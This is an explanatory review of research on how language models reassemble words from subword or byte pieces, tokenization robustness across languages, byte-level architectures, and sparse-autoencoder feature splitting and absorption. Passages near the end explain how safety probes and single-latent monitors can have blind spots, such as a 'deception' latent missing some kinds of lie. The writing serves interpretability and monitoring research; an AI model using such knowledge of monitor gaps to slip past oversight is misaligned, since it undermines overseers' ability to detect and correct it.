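To study failures as well as successes, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, ran the same word through Llama-2-7B twice, once as its usual single token and once in two pieces. They compared the activation at the last piece with the activation of the whole word, and called the cosine similarity between them canonicity:

canonicity = (*h*_split · *h*_whole) / (‖*h*_split‖ ‖*h*_whole‖)

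The cosine similarity between the two activations was measured at layer 30, late enough for the model to have finished processing the word but before the last layer reshapes activations to predict the next token. A value of 1 means the two activations point in the same direction.

When "advanced" is split into "ad + vanced", the model's predictions for the next token are almost the same as after the whole word, and include "technology". The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which measures how far apart they are and is 0 if they are identical, is 0.05. When the split is "advance + d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", treating the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

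| Whole word | Likeliest next token | Split | Canonicity | KL divergence | Likeliest next token after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | in | sh + own | 0.96 | 0.06 | in |
| | | show + n | 0.29 | 4.51 | ights |
| median | household | med + ian | 0.92 | 0.31 | et |
| | | media + n | 0.26 | 5.85 | ation |
| cried | out | c + ried | 0.92 | 0.27 | out |
| | | cr + ied | 0.29 | 4.26 | ie |

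Busigin and Pinter picked these extreme cases from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, but the trend holds across all the words they tested. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matches its top prediction for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

A linguist would split "advanced" into "advance + d" and "shown" into "show + n", but both splits fail. One reason may be that a final "d" could belong to thousands of English words, while a final "vanced" fits hardly any besides "advanced". The last fragment can't be the whole explanation, however, because "po + or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err + or" only 0.48, although both end in "or".

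### What attention passes on

Busigin and Pinter used thousands of such pairs, each with one success and one failure, to find which parts of the network rebuild words from fragments. In one set, the two words share their last fragment, as in "po + or" and "err + or". In the other, they share their first, as in "fo + lder" (0.94) and "fo + od" (0.51).

Their method, activation patching, copies part of one run into another. They run "po + or" and save the vector that one component, such as the attention part of one layer, adds at the last fragment. They run "err + or", replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the activation at layer 30 now resembles "poor" instead of "error", the copied vector must have carried information about "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

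gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

For pairs that share their last fragment, the average similarity to the successful word is 0.44 without a patch, 0.69 after patching the attention output of layer 1, and 0.91 in the successful run itself. The patch therefore closes (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap. (Busigin and Pinter number the layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second.)

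| Shared fragment | Example | Component patched | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or, err + or | Attention, layer 1 | 53% |
| Last | po + or, err + or | Feed-forward, layer 2 (its highest) | 28% |
| First | fo + lder, fo + od | Attention, layer 1 | 1% |
| First | fo + lder, fo + od | Feed-forward, layer 1 | 53% |

When the two runs share the last fragment, only attention can carry over the difference between "po" and "err", so patching it has a large effect. When they share the first fragment instead, attention carries over almost the same vector in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The feed-forward part then produces the difference between the runs, because it combines that vector with the last fragment's own embedding.

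Attention also brings in information from earlier tokens in ordinary text, but it matters much less there. In two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closes 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The signal from attention is small and comes mostly from three of the layer's heads, which together close 39% of the gap. Their outputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Removing the feed-forward output of layer 1 lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

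The patches also change what the model predicts. With the attention patch, its top prediction matches the one it makes for the intended word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5% without the patch. The match rate is 3.9% with a patch from an unrelated word and 60.4% for a successful split.

The two groups disagree about what the feed-forward part does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as looking the word up in an inner lexicon, a store of words much larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup because canonicity rises smoothly as they scale the feed-forward output from zero to its normal size. But they scale the output after the network has computed it, so a word retrieved from a store would probably also produce a smooth curve.

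Models need more layers to rebuild longer words. The final token's activation holds 80% of what distinguishes a two-token word after layer 2, a three-token word after layer 5, and a six-token word after layer 6. The middle tokens pass information along to the final one. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle tokens at once, canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

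### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all 12 models they tested, but the number of layers involved varies. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Tokenizer | Position encoding | Total layers | Layer where 80% of the gap closes, 2 tokens | Same, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | GPT-2 | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2 | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
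| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2 | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | GPT-NeoX | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | BLOOM | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-2 | Learned | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Learned | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | GPT-2 | Learned | 32 | 10 | 14 |

The pattern correlates with position encoding, the way a model represents the order of its tokens. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for every position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding, which many newer models use, makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, as does ALiBi. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a model with rotary encoding can attend to the previous token straight away, while models with the other encodings first have to compute which token that is.

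The tokenizer does not explain the difference. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and the same training data, yet they reach 80% at layers 1 and 5. (GPT-J is also larger, but OPT-6.7B is larger still and takes ten layers.)

GPT-2 begins rebuilding words in its first layer. Kamoda and colleagues showed this from the model's weights alone. They separated the part of the attention score that depends on the two tokens from the parts that depend on their positions. In two of the heads, the token part matches "iens" most strongly with "sap", which gives "sapiens", and "tarian" with "Liber". The position parts favour nearby tokens, so the full score directs attention to nearby fragments that are likely to belong to the same word.

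### Predicting failure

If the early layers decide whether a word comes together, their activations should show how a split will turn out. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 activations of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (*μ*₁) and of the fifth with the lowest (*μ*₀). The direction between the averages serves as a probe:

score = *h* · (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖

In Llama-2-7B, the probe has an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words, and a probe built the same way from words in Wikipedia sentences reaches 0.97. Across the 12 models, the scores range from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify, so a probe that had to classify every word would do worse.

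These experiments use only words that have a single token, because measuring canonicity requires a comparison with the whole-word token. The rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers actually split have no such token. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, and the 22.6% failure rate suggests that composition is less reliable for them.

### Unusual splits of whole texts

A model may answer a question correctly even if it misses a few of the words. Zheng and colleagues measured this on 20 English benchmarks by re-splitting the prompts, without changing a letter, either randomly into finer pieces than the canonical split or into single characters. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. All the models in the table are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers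 trained them further to respond to requests.

| Test | Model | Performance kept, random split | Performance kept, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| 27 languages (Ghosh and Jyothi) | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

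The best result, 93.4%, is remarkable for a model trained only on canonical splits. The lower results overstate how much ability the models keep, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and guessing earns some points. On a set of hard science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy falls from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text is split into characters. That is 42% of its original accuracy, but only about 7 points above the roughly 25% it would score by guessing among four options.

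An unusual split can also help. Splitting text into characters raised Llama-3.1's accuracy at describing what code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. Grouping the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left raised its accuracy at addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Detokenization seems to let models work with character input. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models text split into single characters and checked how many of the canonical tokens they could recover from the activations. They recovered up to 97% in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the directions of these tokens from the early layers onwards, but changed little when they removed them only from late layers. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers reduced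 recovery in every model.

Recovery doesn't predict accuracy across model families, though. On easy science questions, Yang and colleagues recovered at most 54% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and 70% in Llama-3.2-3B, yet Qwen lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy and Llama lost 35.8. Their method looks for activations that resemble token embeddings, so it may miss words that Qwen represents in another form. Within a family, better recovery in early layers goes with smaller accuracy losses, and larger models have both.

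### Why other languages fare worse

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both sets of tests, and random splits reduce its performance about twice as much across 27 languages as in English. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found large differences between languages on the same task. They used splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one, so input length could not explain a drop. Accuracy on science questions barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but it fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian.

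They report that languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces tend to lose more. When they compare questions within a single language, the link is strong in English but weak in Basque and Italian. They also can't separate the tokenizer's effect from the effect of how much text the model trained on in each language.

A model can lose little accuracy under an unusual split because its usual tokens are already short, not because it is robust. Qwen3-8B's tokenizer already cuts Telugu almost into single characters, so an unusual split can hardly make it finer, and the model's accuracy falls only from 42.7% to 42.0% when the text is split into characters. Gemma-3-12B, which has longer Telugu tokens, drops from 44.8% to 36.0%.

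Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same English questions tokenized in several ways raised its accuracy in other languages too. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokenization and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random tokenization. The relative loss from random tokenization stayed at about 9%, so these figures show a general gain in accuracy, not the reduced sensitivity to tokenization that Ghosh and Jyothi claim.

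### What reaches the later layers

When a model successfully combines token fragments into a word, its later activations depend much less on the tokenizer than its early ones do. For example, "sh + own" and "shown" start from entirely different embeddings, but their activations are almost parallel at layer 30. When the model fails to combine the fragments, the difference persists, and the model continues as if it had received another word.

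Models can recognise a word despite an unusual split, but the split can still affect their output. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat unusually split words, and both the base model (before instruction tuning) and the tuned one got more than 90% right. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other was spelled correctly but split unusually, both models did little better than guessing. Base models also tend to continue unusually split text with errors of their own, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Tuned models write normally, apparently because they have learned to answer fluently however the request is spelled.

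Some properties of a word are easier to recover from its fragments than others. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran each word's two fragments separately through six models and added the activations together. In every model and layer, a linear classifier could distinguish simple words such as "dog" from words with internal structure such as "prepared" almost as well from this sum as from the whole word's activation. Word length was recoverable from the sum in only some of the models.

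How closely the sum resembles the whole word varies widely between models. After finding the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, Peng and colleagues could match most sums to the right word even in the later layers of Gemma-2 and Aya-expanse. In Falcon and Qwen2.5 the match broke down towards the last layers, and in two Llama-3 models it broke down very early. When the fragments went through the model together, the Llama models also showed a close match in their middle layers. The six models differ in more than their tokenizers, so the tokenizer may not be the cause of these differences.

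A safety probe applies fixed weights without first rotating the vectors, so canonicity is the more relevant measure. Even a canonicity of 0.95 leaves room for error, since two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart. The probe's score changes only if part of that difference lies along its weights.

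## What do byte-level models learn in place of tokens?

A byte-level model has to assemble every word from its bytes, while a subword model has to assemble only the words that its tokenizer splits. Nothing in the byte-level model's vocabulary marks where a word begins or ends. Some designs deal with this by grouping bytes inside the network. Flat designs run every layer on single bytes, and there is now some evidence that groups resembling tokens form in them too, although the main study gave its model some help.

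### Flat and grouped designs

A flat byte-level model is an ordinary transformer whose tokens are bytes. One example is the TokSuite model with ByT5's tokenizer, which handled spelling errors well. Flat models need more computation because English text has four to five times as many bytes as subword tokens, and every byte passes through every layer. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared several designs trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. A flat byte-level transformer reached 0.859 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.756 for a transformer with GPT-2's tokenizer. Another flat byte-level model, which used more than twice the computation, reached 0.845.

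In grouped designs, a few small layers process single bytes, a much larger network processes one vector per group of bytes, and a few more small layers predict single bytes from its output. The designs differ mainly in how they choose the groups.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, introduced a model from Meta, BLT for short, that groups bytes by how hard they are to predict. A separate small model estimates the probability *p*(*v*) of every possible next byte *v*. A new group, or patch, begins wherever the uncertainty (entropy) of this estimate exceeds a threshold θ:

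−Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*) > θ

In "George R.R. Martin", the uncertainty is high at "G" and again at "e", then stays low, so "G" becomes one patch and the rest of the name becomes another. Patches have no fixed vocabulary, and the same word can be divided into different patches in different contexts. At up to 8 billion parameters, BLT matched Llama 3 models trained with the same amount of computation.

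H-Net, the design that Hwang and colleagues proposed, learns where to cut as part of its own training. It multiplies the activations of neighbouring bytes by learned matrices and compares their directions:

*p*(*t*) = ½ (1 − cos(*W*₁*h*(*t*), *W*₂*h*(*t*−1)))

If the two vectors point the same way, *p*(*t*) is 0, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 1. A new chunk begins when *p*(*t*) is at least 0.5, and only the activation at its first byte goes on to the large network. The target was six bytes per chunk, but the models settled at 4.7 to 4.8, close to the 4.6 bytes of an average GPT-2 token. Most cuts fall at spaces. A version that groups twice sometimes puts several words, such as "the backbone", into one chunk. With one round of grouping, H-Net reached 0.755 bits per byte, level with the subword transformer.

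Grouping bytes saves computation but can make it harder for a model to manipulate letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 12-layer models from scratch and tested them on CUTE, a set of tasks such as inserting or swapping letters. In the grouped models, the first and last layers process bytes, and the ten layers between them do some or all of their work at only one position per word.

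| Design | CUTE score | Training speed (flat = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat byte-level | 62.6% | 1.00 |
| Ten middle layers on words | 0.1% | 2.17 |
| Same, but attention on bytes | 44.0% | 1.31 |
| Same, but feed-forward part on bytes | 2.6% | 1.43 |
| Subword | 29.3% | 2.21 |

The fully grouped model does worse than the subword model, even though it takes bytes as input. Moving attention back to the bytes closes most of the gap with the flat model, while moving the feed-forward part back hardly helps. Grouping lowers performance less in larger models. With 24 layers, the grouped design closest to BLT scored 54.9% and the flat model scored 76.6%.

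### Chunks in a flat model

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for groups in a flat model with 28 layers and about a billion parameters. They gave it prompts that contained the same string twice, along with an instruction to copy it, and recorded which bytes of the first copy the model attended to as it predicted each byte of the second. The strings were ten phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily".

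In the middle layers, the model's attention concentrates on a few positions near the ends of words, and several bytes in a row attend to the same position. If the model copied letter by letter, its attention would move forward one byte at a time. The pattern persists when the researchers remove the spaces. It resembles what happens in subword models, where the last fragment of a split word comes to represent the whole word. The evidence is attention maps averaged over all ten phrases. They cover only part of the network, because three in four layers use a different mechanism, which carries a running summary of the text forward.

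Heavy attention to these positions doesn't prove that later layers could manage with one vector per chunk. To test that, Wang and colleagues made some of the layers work on groups of bytes, without retraining the model. A separate byte-level model with 200 million parameters set the boundaries. Each group started at a byte that this smaller model predicted badly, and the groups averaged about four bytes. The researchers replaced the activations in each group with their average, ran the chosen layers on the averages alone, and added the resulting change back to the individual bytes:

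*h*_new(*i*) = *h*(*i*) + Δ(latest group complete at byte *i*)

If the groups are "quiet" and "birds", the letters b, i, r and d get the change computed for "quiet", and only the s gets the change computed for "birds".

When layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, ran this way, the model did nearly as well as before on spelling tasks, general knowledge and questions about images. Grouping did more harm in earlier layers. The same grouping badly damaged a subword model of similar size in nearly every range of layers tested.

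That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Four subword tokens cover about 18 bytes, or roughly three words, so averaging them blurs whole words together, while averaging four bytes blurs only letters. Wang and colleagues don't report a run with arbitrary groups of four bytes, which would have shown whether the position of the boundaries matters. They also grouped only the bytes in the prompt and left each generated byte separate.

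### Help from the inputs and the training

The model learned its chunks from byte embeddings that already included information about preceding bytes. Like BLT, it adds vectors to each byte's embedding for the strings of five, six, seven and eight bytes that end at that byte. A hash function assigns each string to one of 32,768 rows in a table, so the model needs no vocabulary, though different strings can share a row.

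The shortest of these strings is as long as the words in the copying test, so at the "t" of "quiet" the input already includes a vector for the whole word. If the spaces are removed and the next word starts with "b", the input one letter later includes a vector for "uietb", a string that is very unlikely to have appeared in training. Attention may therefore concentrate at the ends of words partly because the input already identifies the word there.

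Training also helped. For the first 30% of updates, the model received the average embedding of four bytes at a time and predicted the next four bytes in no particular order. This averaging resembles that in the frozen-layer test, and the subword model had no such phase. Wang and colleagues show that the two additions together lower the loss, but they don't show whether the chunks would form without them.

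Results from simpler models suggest that byte-level models would learn at least some word structure without tokens. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained LSTMs on Wikipedia one character at a time, with all spaces removed. In the English model, a single unit tracks the ends of words. A classifier that only set a threshold on this unit found word boundaries with an F1 score of 87.7 out of 100, which penalises both missed and false boundaries. A classifier that used the whole layer scored 93.0. On words new to the classifiers, the single-unit classifier was 77.5% accurate and the whole-layer classifier 90.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

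Some of the errors make linguistic sense. The unit in the German model splits "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe", and it sometimes treats "Los Angeles" as one word. The models seem to track useful units of several sizes, including parts of words and fixed phrases.

*BabyLM's First Words* (Goriely and Buttery, 2025) found similar results with small transformers in 31 languages. The models learned from transcribed speech, one phoneme (speech sound) at a time, with no word boundaries marked. In every language, a linear probe found the boundaries more accurately in the trained model than in an untrained one. Prediction errors also peaked at the starts of words, the same signal that BLT uses to place its patches.

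### Spelling and surprise

Wang and colleagues also compared their byte-level and subword models on CUTE, after training both on tasks of the same kind. The scores are for the models with about a billion parameters.

| Task | Byte-level | Subword |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out a word | 99.8% | 68.6% |
| Swap letters in a word | 99.6% | 9.6% |
| Swap letters in a random string | 100.0% | 73.1% |
| Swap words in a sentence | 98.0% | 97.5% |
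| Average of 19 tasks | 99.56% | 76.44% |

The subword model does worst on letters inside ordinary words. It does much better on random strings, probably because its vocabulary has no long tokens for them, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

The two models also differ in how their loss is distributed over the text. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy, so a byte-level model has a high loss on the first byte and almost none on the others. A subword model predicts a whole token at once, so its loss is divided evenly among the token's bytes. The table shows how much of the text, in bytes, was very easy or very hard for four models to predict.

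| Loss in bits per byte | Flat byte-level | BLT | H-Net | Subword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 23.3% | 25.7% | 22.5% | 1.5% |
| Below 0.1 | 56.6% | 59.2% | 55.8% | 16.3% |
| Above 4 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

When Wang and colleagues averaged the flat model's losses over the spans of subword tokens, the averages closely matched the subword model's loss distribution. Most of the difference between the two models' losses therefore comes from how they divide the text rather than how well they predict it. The three byte-level models have nearly identical loss distributions although only two of them group bytes, which suggests that the text itself determines which positions are hard to predict.

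Wang and colleagues' flat byte-level models had lower bits per byte than their subword models with the same number of parameters, but the subword models were always better when both used the same amount of computation. Running a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so the byte-level advantage seems to come largely from the extra processing steps.

### Where to read a feature

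For the same text, a flat byte-level model produces four to five times as many activations per layer as a subword model, and most of them fall in the middle of a word. Any method that counts tokens therefore covers a different stretch of text in each model. For example, "He is a cardiologist" has 20 bytes, but it would be only four tokens if a subword tokenizer made each word one token.

| Method | One token per word | One token per byte |
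|---|---|---|
| Text available at the last position | All of it | All of it |
| Weight of "cardiologist" in an average | 25% | 60% |
| Weight of the last position in an average | 25% | 5% |
| Scores from which to take a maximum | 4 | 20 |
| Text in a window of the last four tokens | "He is a cardiologist" | "gist" |

Averaging over bytes gives long words more weight. It also dilutes the feature "medical profession" to a twentieth if the feature appears only when the word is complete. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but has more chances to raise a false alarm. It may also pick up meanings that the text doesn't have, such as "card" when the model has read only the first four letters of "cardiologist".

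Reading only at the ends of chunks might solve these problems, if the chunks that Wang and colleagues found are typical. The researcher would have to choose the boundaries, for example from spaces or from the losses of a small model. In BLT and H-Net, a probe could instead read the large middle network, which has one activation per group of bytes, or about as many as a subword model has. But the groups depend on context, so a change earlier in the text can move the positions that the probe reads.

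### Probes on byte-level models

No one appears to have published an SAE or a safety probe for a byte-level model of text. SAEs would probably need some adjustment. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that SAEs trained on individual tokens favour surface-level features even in ordinary models, and proposes training them on longer chunks. In a flat byte-level model, most of the training examples would come from the middle of words, so an SAE might use much of its dictionary for letters and word beginnings.

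The existing probes are older and come from recurrent networks, which compress all earlier input into one state. Hahn and Baroni trained a linear classifier to tell nouns from verbs using the state at a word's last character. With only 20 training words, it reached 89.0% accuracy in German and 95.0% in Italian, although all the words in each language had the same ending. Accuracy was 65.1% and 82.8% for a network trained only to reproduce isolated words, so spelling explains only part of the result.

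Their probe for German plurals generalised less well. They trained it on nouns that form the plural with -n, -s or -e, and it was 71.5% accurate on other nouns of this kind but only 60.8% accurate on nouns that change only a vowel, such as "Apfel" and "Äpfel". For a probe on a model with whole words as tokens, accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 74.2%. The character-level probe seems to have relied more on particular endings than on a general feature for "plural".

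The best-known result at the level of whole texts comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a byte-level recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, then trained a linear classifier on its final state to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier was 92.88% accurate with all the units and 92.30% accurate with just one. When the researchers fixed that unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, so the unit influences the output as well as correlating with sentiment.

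The approach lost some of its advantage on longer documents. Radford and colleagues suggest that a byte-level network's final state reflects the last few sentences more than the whole document. A transformer may not have this problem because it can attend directly to earlier bytes, but a probe that reads activations only at the last byte of a long prompt would need to be tested for it.

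## Does tokenization split one concept into several features?

A subword vocabulary often has several entries for one word, such as "short", "SHORT" and "short" with a space in front. Researchers using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features find latents that respond to particular words or tokens, and a more general latent sometimes fails to activate where one of these does. The tokenizer may not be the cause, since an SAE can split a feature that the model represents with a single direction, and a model may represent common forms of a text better than rare ones.

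### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one general latent divides into several narrower ones. For example, a larger sparse autoencoder may replace a latent for punctuation marks with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*).

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent still exists but fails to activate on some inputs because a narrower latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A Is for Absorption* while studying first letters, a property with an obvious right answer for every word. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word. They then looked for latents with similar directions in Gemma Scope,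 Google's published set of SAEs for the model.

One SAE had two latents for words that start with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. This is ordinary splitting, and a researcher who finds both latents can use them together. The letter S was more of a problem, because a latent that seems to detect words starting with S misses one of them. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 activates on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short".

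| Latent | Activates on | Cosine similarity with the S probe |
|---|---|---|
| 6510 | Most words that start with S, but not "short" | 0.52 |
| 1085 | "short", "SHORT" and other variants | 0.12 |

Latent 1085 points only slightly in the direction of the S probe, but it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 along that direction, compared with 0.52 from latent 6510. When Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085, the model's score for the letter S fell sharply. When they kept the part along the probe's direction and removed the rest, the score barely changed. The model has the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE represents it in latent 1085, the latent for that word.

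### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption probably results from the penalty on active latents in an SAE's training. For one common design, the loss is:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Suppose the activation at "short" is *s* + *w*, where *s* is the direction for "starts with S" and *w* represents everything else about the word. Two dictionaries can reconstruct this activation perfectly.

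| Directions in the dictionary | Active latents on "short" | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* and *w* | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| *s* and *s* + *w* | 1 | 0 | λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, although its latent for *s* has an exception. Its loss on other words is no higher, because the latent for "short" doesn't activate on them. This works because "short" always starts with S, so the narrow feature never occurs without the general one.

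Absorption became more common as the SAEs became wider or sparser. Chanin and colleagues probably undercount it, because they count only cases where one latent has a much larger effect than all others and the general latent doesn't activate at all.

Splitting affects features for meaning as well as features for spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

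### A monitor with gaps

A monitor built on a single latent would miss these exceptions. Latent 6510 has an activation of exactly zero on "short", as it does on words that start with other letters. Lowering the alarm threshold can't catch such a case without flagging everything else that scores zero.

Linear probes on the full activation don't have this problem. The S probe correctly classified "short", and none of the SAEs Chanin and colleagues tested had first-letter latents as accurate as the probes. Combining several latents helps when a feature has split into two or three, but absorption can put pieces of the feature in many latents, each for a different word.

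Chanin and colleagues warn that a latent labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, though they tested only first letters. A word's first letter is fixed, but few words always indicate deception, so a deception latent might miss particular kinds of lie rather than particular words. Those gaps would be harder to find because there is no list of right answers to check against.

### Latents for single words

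Latents that respond to one word are the likeliest to absorb more general features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of SAEs. They looked at the 20 tokens that activate each latent most strongly and applied three tests:

- The second-highest activation is at least 30% below the highest.
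- The same word fills at least 12 of the 20 places.
- The token starts with a space, which excludes most word fragments.

A latent for "triangle" qualifies even though it also activates on "Triangle" and "triangular", because variants of a word count as the same. Such latents group vocabulary entries instead of splitting them.

In GPT-2 Small, only 364 of 294,912 latents (0.12%) pass all three tests. Cho and colleagues give 1.48% because they divide the total for 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. Without the third test, the count rises to 4,227, so more than 90% of the latents that pass the first two tests respond to a token with no space in front, such as a word fragment.

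Of the 364 latents, 331 are in the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B, single-token latents appear to be spread throughout the network, with no more than 6% in any layer. But that count used a different method, which selects latents whose directions closely match a single token's embedding and takes at most the top 1% in each layer. That limit would have hidden a concentration like GPT-2's.

To test whether these latents affect the model's output, Cho and colleagues subtracted them from the activation one at a time and measured the model's score for the word as the next token. They ran 208 tests, each on one layer of a model with one set of SAEs. In 178 of them, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random latents of similar strength.

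The average effect depends on depth. With Gemma-2-2B's Gemma Scope SAEs, the score fell by 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. If nothing else changed, this would lower the odds of the word by about 2% and 23%, respectively. Removing latents from early layers had little direct effect on the output but changed later layers more.

Some of the drop may come from choosing latents that resemble the word's embedding. The effect was still significant in eight of nine comparisons with other latents that resembled an embedding just as closely. The test shows that a latent makes its word more likely to come next, but not that the model needs the latent to understand the word.

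The way an SAE is trained also matters. Cho and colleagues compared two kinds of SAE on the same models and found that removing the latents for the same words had a larger effect with one kind than with the other. Both kinds used the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference.

### Taking tokens out of the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, attribute token-specific latents to the training data, in which some short strings occur millions of times more often than others. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in a published set of GPT-2 SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Cho and colleagues used the same set and found only one single-token latent in layer 8, the layer that Dooms and Wilhelm studied most closely. However, Dooms and Wilhelm use a different definition, which counts latents that a token can activate on its own, even if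 several tokens share the latent.

Their remedy is a lookup table *L* with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The reconstruction at token *t* becomes:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c* + *L*(*t*)

The table supplies what is typical of the token, so the latents only have to supply what the context adds. With the table, fewer than 5% of latents activated on any single token, and the SAEs needed about 25% fewer active latents to reconstruct equally well. In a small blind comparison, the average complexity of the latents in one design rose from 1.7 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). A mistake prevented the table in one of the other SAEs from training.

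Dooms and Wilhelm didn't measure absorption, and the table might make it worse for properties such as first letters. The table's vectors for "short", "snake" and "steam" would already include the direction for "starts with S", so a latent for the letter would have almost nothing left to reconstruct.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A more direct remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It has one dictionary, but its training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself. Their largest version has 65,536 latents and makes five reconstructions, from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. The main loss adds up the errors:

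loss = Σₘ ‖*h* − *ĥ*ₘ‖²

Here *ĥ*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short", the smallest reconstruction lacks the direction for S, and the loss rises. The smaller reconstructions therefore favor early latents that are general and have no exceptions. The loss does not discourage the exception in this way if both latents are among the first 2,048.

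The researchers compared the design with BatchTopK, a standard kind of SAE, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Both averaged 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
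| Relative training time | 1 | About 1.5 |

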